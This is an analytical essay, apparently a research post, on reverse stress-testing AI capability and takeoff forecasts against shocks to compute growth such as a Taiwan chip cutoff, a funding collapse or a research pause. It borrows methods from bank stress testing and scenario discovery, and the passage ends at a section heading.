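Suppose compute doubles every six months in the baseline. A company with 1 unit of compute now would have 4 units in a year, of which 3 would be new. If it gets 62 per cent fewer new chips, it adds only 1.14 units and ends the year with 2.14. That is 1.1 doublings instead of 2, so its compute has grown at a fraction f = 0.55 of the baseline rate. If it gets no new chips, f is 0, but the company still has its original unit.

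In later years, the effect depends largely on how fast the remaining factories expand. If they grow as fast as the whole industry would have, the company's compute gradually approaches 38 per cent of its baseline level. That is a loss of 1.4 doublings, or about eight months of growth, and it stays constant however long Taiwan is cut off. If they grow more slowly, the gap widens every year. A forecaster who enters "62 per cent fewer chips" without giving a growth rate for the remaining factories therefore leaves most of the shock unspecified.

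In the model, the chip shortage should also start later than the factory shutdown, because chips already in production and any stockpiles would keep AI companies supplied for a while. Epoch AI assumes 12 weeks between the production of a logic chip and the sale of the finished product, and 8 weeks for packaging and memory.

### From compute growth to the time horizon

The next link runs from compute to capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive one from two equations:

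Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The horizon depends on effective compute, A·C. Experiments improve the algorithms. The parameter λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β, as in METR's model, sets how quickly further gains get harder.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiment compute grows steadily, this rate settles down to a constant. It can stay constant only if A^β grows exactly as fast as E^λ, which means that

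growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of the horizon is then ε times the growth rate of A·C. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, both grow at the same rate g as total compute, and

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, everything in front of g is a fixed number. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

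The researchers used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to test whether ε is constant, since models in one family share algorithms and differ mainly in compute. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after a correction for models whose training data did not suit their size. The fit is good, but the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. They had only 30 data points and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattens a little at the top.

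If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. It delays a one-week horizon at 50 per cent by two years if ε is constant, but by seven years if ε falls, as the test data weakly suggest. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

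These dates are based on a horizon that doubled every seven months. If it doubled every four months instead, AI would reach the 2,000-hour milestone in early 2029, and only about the last year before then would fall in the slow period. The proportional rule may still hold, but if the faster trend is right, the published delays are probably too long.

The rule also leaves out human researchers. When Whitfill and his colleagues added them, using OpenAI's recent staff growth, halving compute growth reduced the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Adding AI researchers would change the result much more.

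### What companies and governments may do

The ECB did not let banks assume any new government rescue. AI forecasts need a similar rule, because an AI company can respond very effectively to a chip shortage by cutting off customers and using their share of the compute for research.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, in an illustrative calibration, that an AI company at full speed uses half of its compute for capabilities research and 5 per cent for safety research, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. If the company responded to a shock by moving all of the customers' compute to capabilities research, that share would rise from 50 to 95 per cent, or 0.93 doublings. With compute doubling every six months, this is as much research compute as the company normally adds in about five and a half months. It could do this only once, and it would lose the revenue from customers. That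 might be acceptable in a blockade, particularly with government support, but in a funding collapse the company would need its customers more and might well move compute from research to customers.

Governments are harder to predict. In a war they might reserve scarce chips for a national AI project, which would speed up one company and slow the rest, or they might divert the chips to weapons. The clearest approach is to run the shock first with no response, then with a short list of permitted responses, and to publish both delays. Readers can then see how much of the forecast's resilience depends on responses that may never happen.

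### Running the test

Under the proportional rule, the example needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose compute growth immediately falls to a fraction f of its baseline rate, stays there for D years and then returns to baseline.

If the shock ends before AI reaches the milestone, AI has made only f·D years' worth of progress in D years. The missing progress is the delay, (1 − f)·D. If AI reaches the milestone while the shock is still going on, the whole journey takes T/f years where it would have taken T, so the delay is T/f − T. In general,

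delay = the smaller of (1 − f) · D and T · (1/f − 1)

The table applies this with T = 2.3 years. The severities and durations are illustrative.

| Shock | f | D (years) | (1 − f) · D | T · (1/f − 1) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwan stops all growth in compute | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | no limit | 1.0 |
| Funding collapse halves growth in compute | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Long, mild squeeze on funding or chips | 0.75 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

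The funding collapse is only half as severe as the loss of Taiwan, but it delays the milestone more because it lasts three times as long. The ten-year squeeze delays the milestone least. AI reaches it after 3.1 years, so the other seven years of the squeeze would delay only later milestones.

A complete cutoff delays the milestone by exactly as long as it lasts, so the delay is as uncertain as the cutoff's duration. If rival chipmakers needed 20 months to replace TSMC, the delay would be 1.7 years. A less severe shock causes a shorter delay. With Bloomberg's 62 per cent loss of chips, f is 0.55 and a one-year shock delays the milestone by about five months, less than half the delay from a complete cutoff.

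For a shock that starts later, T is the time left until the milestone when the shock begins. If the funding collapse begins a year from now, 1.3 years are left, and the delay falls from 1.5 years to 1.3. If it begins in three years, this milestone will already have passed.

The full year of delay from a complete cutoff is probably an overestimate. The proportional rule assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker justify this by noting that inputs are growing so fast that the adjustment takes only months, but in a complete cutoff inputs don't grow at all. The company can still run experiments on its old chips, so its algorithms keep improving, though more and more slowly. The paper's equations would give a delay that starts below a year and approaches a full year only some time after the company can get new chips again.

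A forecaster can report such a test briefly. For the loss of Taiwan, the report would include the baseline date (2.3 years away), the date after a year without growth in compute (at most 3.3 years away), the assumption that companies don't respond, and a note that the forecaster has not estimated the chance of a blockade.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* comes with a web app that does the same for any path of compute, in dollars or in units of computation. The dollar version is convenient for modeling a funding collapse because it assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at the historical rate, so compute still grows somewhat even if spending stops growing.

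### Takeoff itself

The delay rule works only while compute limits research. In its equation, algorithmic progress depends only on experiments, so AI that does researchers' work can't speed it up. This simplification is tolerable for the period before the milestone but bad for takeoff.

In the AI Futures Model, the speed of takeoff depends on how the time needed to double research speed changes from one doubling to the next. If only research taste improves, with no added compute or further gains in coding, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before at the median settings. Under the same assumption, each doubling is faster than the last in 38 per cent of the simulations, and takes at most about 0.7 times as long in 17 per cent.

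If the first doubling takes one unit of time and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then six doublings take

1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ = (r⁶ − 1) / (r − 1)

This comes to 9.9 units for r = 1.2 and 2.9 units for r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes four months, again only as an illustration, six doublings take 40 months in the slow case and just under 12 months in the fast one.

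A chip cutoff at the start of takeoff would create roughly these conditions, because compute would stop growing. In the slow case, each doubling takes longer than the last and takeoff would have depended on new chips to compensate, so the cutoff matters a lot. In the fast case, all six doublings finish before a one-year cutoff ends, so the cutoff can only remove the extra speed that new chips would have added. Losing chips that are already installed would be worse in both cases, because even self-improving AI needs computers to run on.

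The same blockade could lengthen takeoff by years or barely affect it, depending on a ratio that the forecasters estimated from little evidence. A stress test of takeoff should run the shock at several values of this ratio and report the results separately, because averaging them would give a moderate delay that fits neither case.

### Can labour replace compute?

Whether takeoff could continue without new chips depends largely on how well more researchers, human or artificial, can make up for missing compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2 per cent more compute per worker. If the elasticity is above 1, a large enough supply of labour can compensate for a fixed supply of compute, but if it is below 1, adding researchers eventually contributes almost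 nothing unless compute grows too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity by comparing changes in compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 with changes in wages and the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute replace each other easily.

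Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. They did this because experiments that are informative about small models may be much less informative about large ones, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

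It's hard to choose between the two estimates. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the estimate based on experiments, because the assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance. The problem with the simpler estimate is that taking the size of the leading models into account changed the result enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

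The AI Futures Model falls in between, with an elasticity of about 0.87 between coding labour and experiment compute at its median settings. It can still produce very fast takeoffs because better research taste makes every experiment more valuable, which simply adding workers does not.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity above 1 makes an explosion of software progress possible with a fixed stock of chips, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off the explosion. If the higher estimate is right, a chip blockade should do limited damage once AI can replace researchers, but if the lower one is right, a blockade could stop takeoff until the chips return.

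### Slower growth, missing chips and pauses

The same length of interruption can cause quite different delays, depending on whether it stops the chips or the research. Gan's simple model shows this by following one AI company from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. More capable AI also speeds up research, by a factor that depends on its capability, not on the date. Takeoff therefore needs a fixed total of research capacity, summed over the months, and ends when the company has accumulated it.

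Suppose the company pauses its research for a year while its chips keep arriving. When it restarts, it has twice the research capacity it had at the beginning. The time t that it then needs, in months, follows from

2 · (2^(t/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

The left-hand side is what the company accumulates in t months with twice the capacity, and the right-hand side is the total it would have accumulated in 18 months without a pause. The solution is t = 11.2 months. Takeoff therefore ends 23.2 months after its original start, so the 12-month pause delays it by only 5.2 months. The other results in the table come from the same equations.

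| Shock at the start of takeoff | Takeoff ends after (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 0 |
| Compute grows at half its usual rate throughout | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Research pauses for a year, but chips keep arriving | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| No new chips for a year, but research continues | 25.1 | 7.1 |
| Research pauses for a year and no new chips arrive | 30.0 | 12.0 |

In this model, a year without new chips is worse than a year without research. A company that pauses research starts a year late but with much better equipment. A company without new chips keeps working through the year, but in every later month it has half the research capacity it would otherwise have had. If compute grew more slowly, the pause could easily be the worse shock, because the paused company would gain less by waiting.

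The rebound can't recover more than the 18 months that takeoff would have taken anyway, so a long pause is mostly real delay. Gan calculates that with a 36-month pause, the leading country would finish at month 39.6, which is 21.6 months late. Kokotajlo has suggested more generally that a takeoff that starts late might be extremely fast because of the compute accumulated by then.

Gan built the model to study agreements between rival countries, where chips accumulated during a pause are a danger. If the leading country stops at the start of the pause and a rival six months behind secretly continues, the rival needs 12 months to catch up. If both sides first comply for a year, the rival needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has also accumulated chips during the pause. The capability gap is the same, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

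All of this assumes that compute keeps growing at full speed during the pause, whatever companies are allowed to do with it. That is surely right for OpenAI's 11 days, which is too short a pause to make anyone cancel a data centre, but much less certain for a pause of several years. Companies could still use new chips to serve customers with existing AI, but some investors had presumably paid for those chips in the hope of better AI. If investment stopped along with research, a one-year pause would cause the full 12-month delay in the last row of the table.

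## Working back from a broken forecast

To run a reverse stress test on a takeoff forecast, the analyst chooses a failure and then solves for the shocks that would cause it. Solving for the shocks is easy arithmetic when the takeoff model is simple. Choosing the failure is harder than in banking, because takeoff has no equivalent of the capital ratio and people use the same forecast for different purposes.

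### What counts as a broken forecast

The simplest failure is a milestone that arrives late by a stated amount. That delay should be longer than forecasters' ordinary revisions. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved by more than a year between two updates without any shock, so with a six-month threshold, ordinary changes of mind would count as failures. Two years is safely above that, and is about how long it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 2.1 years. The choice is still a judgement, whereas the ECB could base its 300 points on losses in past crises.

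The milestone's definition also needs to stay fixed during the test. The AI Futures Project now defines the Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is fairly precise, though no company is likely to face that choice.

A takeoff can also start on time and then stall. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, models self-improving AI. In the model, progress accelerates only if the returns to software research are above 1, roughly meaning that doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. An analyst could set the failure threshold as a duration, for instance a takeoff that lasts twice as long as in the baseline. This is more practical than using returns of 1 as the threshold, because returns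 depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and a blockade changes neither directly.

A government may care more about who reaches the milestone first than about the date. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and a shock hits only that company. Six months without growth in compute would wipe out the lead, and so would a year at half the usual growth. A war over Taiwan could have this effect if Chinese companies kept buying chips from Chinese factories while American companies lost their supply. A shock that hit every developer equally would leave the order unchanged, even if it delayed them all by years.

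The baseline may already contain a change of leader. In the model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with much less compute than the leaders catch up in the long run, as long as some algorithmic progress spreads through the whole field. The paper adds that they would catch up more slowly if the leaders kept their best methods secret. An analyst testing for a change of leader therefore has to say who leads in the baseline, and when.

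Finally, a forecast can fail its users when the plan they based on it stops being the best one. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives an example from regulation. Governments could restrain dangerous AI by monitoring large clusters of chips, but better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. Estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that training such a model now takes 1,000 times as much compute as the largest unmonitored cluster can supply. The plan would then work for another 6.3 years at the slow rate, or 1.7 years at the fast rate. If governments need four years to negotiate the agreement, the plan would stop working at the fast rate before the agreement was in place.

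### Forecasts that come true too early

Faster progress broke that plan, so a reverse test should look for shocks in both directions. In the running example, the milestone is 28 months away, and the analyst might count arrival a year early as a failure. If f is the growth rate of compute as a multiple of its baseline rate, a temporary boost lasting D brings the milestone forward by (f − 1) · D, provided the boost ends before AI reaches it. Doubling the growth rate for a year would be enough, as would 75 per cent faster growth for the whole 16 months before the early arrival.

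An algorithmic breakthrough could break the forecast at once by making the time horizon eight times longer. That is three doublings, or a year's progress in the example, where the horizon doubles every four months. Moving all of the customers' compute to research would gain only about five and a half of those twelve months, using Gan's illustrative shares.

A milestone forecast for 28 months from now can arrive at most 28 months early, but 30 years late. An analyst who uses the same threshold in both directions will therefore tend to find more ways for the milestone to be late.

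### Solving for the shock

Take a two-year delay as the failure. Under the delay rule, the delay is the smaller of (1 − f) · D and T · (1/f − 1), so both have to be at least two years:

(1 − f) · D ≥ 2, which gives D ≥ 2 / (1 − f)

T · (1/f − 1) ≥ 2, which gives f ≤ T / (T + 2)

To meet the first condition, the shock must last two years if compute stops growing, or four years if its growth halves.

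The second condition sets how severe the shock must be. With T at 28 months, f can be at most 28/52, or about 54 per cent. At that rate, 28 months of progress takes 52 months, so AI reaches the milestone exactly two years late. If more growth remains, the delay is less than two years, however long the slowdown lasts.

Together the two conditions define the breaking set, which is all combinations of severity and duration that cause a two-year delay. The table shows the edge of this set for a shock that starts now and for one that starts in a year. In the second case, the milestone is 16 months away when the shock starts, and the limit on f falls to 16/40, or 40 per cent.

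| Growth left during the shock (% of baseline) | Shortest breaking shock, starting now (years) | Shortest breaking shock, starting in a year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 4.0 | never breaks |
| 54 | 4.3 | never breaks |
| 75 | never breaks | never breaks |

If the shock starts a year later, a severe one still breaks the forecast, but a halving no longer does. A forecast that gets through its first year without a shock is therefore safer against moderate slowdowns but no safer against a long, complete stop.

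The table's results also depend on small differences in growth. A slowdown that leaves 50 per cent of growth breaks the forecast after four years, while one that leaves 55 per cent never does, and nobody can estimate a war's effect on compute to within five percentage points. Bloomberg's 62 per cent loss of advanced chips left 55 per cent of baseline growth in the first year, slightly too much to break the forecast. If the loss of Taiwan's packaging plants stopped growth completely for two years, the same war would break the forecast by a wide margin.

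### How much progress depends on new compute

The calculation so far assumes that all progress depends on growth in compute. Suppose instead that only a share w of it does and the rest continues regardless. During a shock, progress then runs at this fraction of its baseline rate:

1 − w · (1 − f)

For a two-year delay, this fraction must again be no more than 28/52, so w · (1 − f) must be at least 24/52, or 0.46. In a complete halt, f is zero, so w must be at least 0.46. If w is lower, even a permanent halt in compute growth cannot break the forecast. With w at 0.4, for example, AI would reach the milestone after 47 months instead of 28, a delay of 19 months.

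| Share of progress that depends on compute growth (w) | How long a complete halt must last (years) | How long a halving must last (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | never breaks |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | never breaks |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | never breaks |
| 0.4 | never breaks | never breaks |

The second row of this table corresponds roughly to the version of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model that includes human researchers, in which a halving reduces the horizon's growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. That change is just enough to take the halving out of the breaking set, because the longest delay it can cause is then 23 months. Their estimate assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. If hiring slowed along with compute, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* describes as plausible, the original rule would hold again and w would be close to 1.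 A funding collapse would probably slow hiring, but a blockade might not, so the right value of w may differ between shocks.

For a much lower estimate, one can assume that better algorithms don't depend on compute at all. Then w is just the share of compute in the growth of effective compute:

w = log(yearly growth in compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about 4-fold a year and effective compute, conservatively, 10-fold, which gives w = 0.60. It also cites an estimate that algorithms alone improve 6-fold a year. Combined with 4-fold growth in training compute, that would make effective compute grow 24-fold a year and give w = 0.44. Figures from the same paper therefore put w on either side of 0.46. *The Closing Window* gives a wider range for algorithmic improvement, from 3-fold to 60-fold, which puts w between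 0.56 and 0.25.

The assumption that algorithms don't depend on compute holds for only some of them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, a technique that stabilises training and has helped both small and large models. But many important improvements help large models much more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the Transformer had the same effect as using 6 times as much compute. The multiple rose to 28 at 10¹⁷ operations, and extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives about 91.

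These experiments come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which concludes that limits on compute might make new algorithms harder to discover as well as less useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case, where better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing, progress continues for a while and then stops. A constant w can't represent this, because progress would depend more on compute the longer compute stayed flat.

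*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives the best reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they had large training runs to work with. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The past record can't settle this, because compute was growing throughout.

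Today w is probably above 0.46, since AI companies find most of their improvements by running experiments on chips, but the margin is uncertain. If w is below 0.46, it doesn't matter whether a blockade lasts two years or ten. An analyst would therefore do better to spend the next month finding out how much researchers can discover with a fixed amount of compute than refining an estimate of the blockade's length.

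### Working back from a slow takeoff

The delay rule doesn't cover takeoff, but the same approach works with other equations. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post based on a modified AI Futures Model, compares a takeoff in which compute stops growing with one in which a company also loses nine tenths of its research and training compute. The median result is that the loss makes takeoff about 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

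The post's equations imply that dividing compute by k makes takeoff slower by a factor of k^q, where q is a constant between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if ideas very quickly get harder to find. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut gives q = log₁₀ 6 = 0.78. Suppose the forecast fails if takeoff lasts twice as long as predicted. Solving k^0.78 = 2 gives k = 2.4, so the company would have to lose about 59 per cent of its compute permanently. The two ends of the interval give losses of 54 and 72 per cent.

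A blockade can't cause such a loss, because it only stops new chips from arriving. The analyst has to look for events that take existing chips out of use, such as attacks on data centres, a long power failure, or a government seizing or capping compute.

This example also shows how the form of a model can distort a reverse test. Many takeoff models multiply all the training compute accumulated so far by today's algorithmic efficiency. If the analyst models the cut by dividing accumulated compute by ten, capability immediately drops tenfold, although the company still has its best AI. This makes the forecast look too easy to break. If the analyst cuts only future additions to compute, every new algorithm still improves all past training, so takeoff slows by about half or less and the forecast looks too hard to break. The post avoids both errors by applying new algorithms only to compute spent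 from then on.

In Gan's model, delaying the end of an 18-month takeoff by two years requires a pause of about 39 months if new chips keep arriving, or 24 months if they don't.

### Searching a model with many inputs

An analyst can solve the running example by hand because it has few inputs, but the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Testing every combination of five values for each would take about 10²³ runs, so the analyst has to sample the combinations and look for a pattern in the failures.

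In 2010, Ben Bryant and Rob Lempert set out a method for this called scenario discovery. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant 2009) gives its purpose as finding the plausible future conditions in which a policy leads to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. The analyst runs the model thousands of times with different inputs and marks every run that ends in failure. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a range for each of a few inputs, that contains most of the failures and few other runs.

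The usual algorithm is PRIM. It starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one edge, choosing the slice that most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) compares it with CART, which sorts the runs with a decision tree. CART often scores better, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

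Two numbers measure the quality of a box:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

A box with high coverage misses few failures, and a box with high density contains few false alarms. Shrinking the box usually raises density but lowers coverage. Analysts also prefer a box that restricts only two or three inputs, because they can describe it in a sentence.

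In the running example, with w set back to 1, random draws of remaining growth between 0 and 100 per cent and duration between 0 and 6 years lead to a two-year delay in about 28 per cent of cases. The box "growth at or below half of baseline for at least three years" has a coverage of 85 per cent and a density of 95 per cent. The box is a good summary, but most of the failures it misses are complete or nearly complete stops that last between two and three years. A severe war over Taiwan could easily be one of them, so an analyst should look at the failures outside the box before publishing it.

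The 28 per cent depends on the ranges the analyst chose to search, so it is not a probability of failure. With durations of up to ten years, it would be 38 per cent.

Bryant and Lempert applied the method to energy policy, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a modelling package, repeats the analysis with their data. The policy failed in 89 of 882 runs, which varied nine inputs. The narrowest box contained 45 runs, all of them failures, but it restricted six inputs and missed about half of the failures. A wider box restricted four inputs and contained 75 per cent of the failures (its coverage), and 77 per cent of the runs in it were failures (its density). One of the four restrictions was not statistically significant, and without it coverage was 76 per cent and density 72 per cent. The policy tended to fail when biomass was scarce, the fallback supply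 was expensive, and consumers hardly reduced their demand as prices rose. The 21 failures outside this box had no clear pattern, and PRIM found no acceptable second box.

That significance test matters because PRIM can fit chance patterns in the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this among PRIM's drawbacks, along with a tendency to settle on a box that is better than similar boxes but not the best overall. Repeating the search on random subsets of the runs is another check. In the tutorial, the three inputs in the final box appeared in all ten repetitions, while most of the others appeared in two or none.

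Takeoff modellers already have some of what they need for a reverse stress test. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a summary of 10,000 runs of an older takeoff model. It would be simple to mark the runs in such a set where the forecast fails, but these runs vary the model's parameters and contain no shocks. A reverse stress test would add at least three inputs to each run: the start, severity and duration of a shock.

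Thomas Kwa, who built METR's two-equation model, did an informal reverse stress test of its parameters. His median date for the automation of 99 per cent of AI research is mid 2032, and he looked for settings that would move it past 2036. Strongly diminishing returns to research moved it only to 2034. Slow automation was not enough either, unless AI needed more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73 per cent. He concluded that a date past 2036 would require both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation, or else an AI industry that stalls or deliberately slows down. His sensitivity analysis varied one parameter at a time, so he inferred this combination without searching for it, and a search might find others.

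Kwa also points out that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A search of the model for ways to break the forecast would probably find this parameter before it found a war. That would be useful because it would show that the forecast depends more on an assumption about time horizons than on peace in the Taiwan Strait.

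### Turning the numbers back into events

The analyst then has to find events that could stop compute growth for two years. The loss of Taiwan is the obvious candidate, but if rival chipmakers needed 20 months to catch up with TSMC, as one estimate has it, the stop would end four months too early to break the forecast. The leading AI developers could also gain time by buying compute from others. Together they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If they could buy the other half, their compute would double without any new chips, which in the example would gain them six months. The stop would then have to last two and a half years to break the forecast.

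A funding collapse works more slowly. Suppose spending on chips stops growing but doesn't fall. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance each year, so compute still grows. In the example, compute normally grows 4-fold a year. With flat spending, its growth rate eventually falls to log 1.49 / log 4, or 29 per cent of baseline, and the table's formula gives a breaking duration of 2.8 years. That is too short, because flat spending still adds a lot to the existing stock at first. Compute would grow at 72 per cent of its baseline rate in the first year, and it would take about 3.9 years of flat spending to cause the two-year delay.

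The mildest shocks in the breaking set look more like a change of trend than an event. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors are likely to expand compute in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before each new step, with each step taking longer to complete. A tenfold increase takes 20 months in the example. The forecast would break only if tenfold increases repeatedly took more than three years.

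Several moderate shocks can also break it together. As long as AI has not yet reached the milestone, the lost progress simply adds up:

(1 − f₁) · D₁ + (1 − f₂) · D₂ + … ≥ 2 years

Suppose a slump halves compute growth for two years, a blockade then stops it for eight months, and a ban on new data centres stops it for another four. The losses are 12, 8 and 4 months, which add up to two years, although no single shock causes a delay of more than one year. The shocks can have gaps between them, provided the gaps total no more than 16 months. If the blockade and the ban happened during the slump instead, each could remove only the remaining half of growth, and the total loss would be 18 months.

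Real shocks are often connected, so the analyst shouldn't combine them at random. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, criticise tests of investment portfolios that change only one asset price, since American shares would be unlikely to fall by 30 per cent without affecting bonds or exchange rates. Their method uses past market data to work out how the other prices would move. There is no comparable record of chip supply, AI funding and government bans, so a forecaster has to reason through the connections. For example, an eight-month blockade might frighten investors enough to halve compute growth for another 32 months after it ends. That combination breaks the forecast, although the blockade itself causes only a third of the delay.

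## Judging which breaking shocks are plausible

The breaking set contains every shock severe enough to break the forecast, however implausible. Compute growth could stop for two years because of a war over Taiwan, or because earthquakes destroyed advanced chip factories on three continents in the same month. Both shocks break the forecast, but the earthquakes are too unlikely to justify much preparation. The analyst therefore has to rank the shocks by plausibility before anyone can use the result.

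Flood and Korenko point out in *Systematic Scenario Selection* that the worst scenarios tend to be the least plausible. According to McNeil's *Scenario Sets, Risk Measures and Stress Testing Part 1*, regulators want scenarios that are both severe and plausible but give no clear guidance on how to find them. Statisticians have proposed two kinds of search. An analyst can set a minimum plausibility and look for the worst scenario that meets it, or, as in a reverse stress test, set a level of damage and look for the most probable scenario that causes it.

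### The worst shock within a plausibility limit

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, start from plausibility. They measure how far a scenario lies from what is expected, in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical size of a variable's fluctuations, so a move of one is ordinary and a move of five is extreme.) For several variables at once they use the Mahalanobis distance:

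distance = √[ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ) ]

Here r is the scenario, μ is the expected value of each variable, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the variables fluctuate and how closely they move together. If share prices and house prices usually fall together, a scenario where both fall has a shorter distance than one where share prices fall and house prices rise.

The analyst chooses a maximum distance, and a computer searches everything within it for the largest loss. Breuer and colleagues tried this on a model portfolio of loans worth €1 million. They first picked a scenario by hand, a 3 per cent fall in GDP, which had a distance of 5.42. It reduced the bank's expected profit on Swiss franc loans to the weaker borrowers from €16,001 to €15,950. The search then found a scenario with the same distance in which the bank lost €98,101. This was mainly because the franc rose, which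 increased what the borrowers owed in euros and made more of them default.

The worst scenario also depended on the limit. For franc loans to the safer borrowers, a limit of four standard deviations gave a worst case in which the franc fell, because the bank's margin, paid in francs, was then worth less in euros. With a limit of six, the worst case was a rise in the franc and a wave of defaults, so an analyst who had looked only at moderate shocks would have been watching for a move in the wrong direction.

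The distances are only as reliable as the statistics used to calculate them. Under a normal distribution, a fall 5.42 standard deviations below expectation would happen about once in 30 million years. Breuer and colleagues don't claim this, and their simulated data were not normally distributed, but a reader could easily take 5.42 to mean "practically never". Yet the euro area's GDP fell by more than 4 per cent in 2009, the year the paper appeared.

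### The most probable way to fail

McNeil and Smith (2012), in *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, name both searches as they apply to an insurance company. The "least solvent likely event" is the scenario, out of a set of likely ones, that leaves the company poorest. The "most likely ruin event" is the most likely of the scenarios that ruin it.

"Most likely" needs a definition, because any exact combination of numbers has a probability of practically zero. McNeil (2012), in *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency*, gives two options. Density is how concentrated probability is around a scenario, and depth is how far inside the range of possibilities the scenario lies. With two variables, a scenario's depth is the smallest probability that a straight line through it can cut off on one side, so scenarios near the edge have a low depth.

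Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, use density. Their most likely loss scenario is also called the design point, a term from structural engineering, where it means the most probable way for a structure to fail. If the shocks follow a normal distribution and each adds to the loss in proportion to its size, the design point is

z* = μ + [(ℓ − cᵀμ) / (cᵀΣc)] · Σc

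where ℓ is the loss that counts as failure and c lists how much one unit of each shock adds to the loss.

### Two shocks

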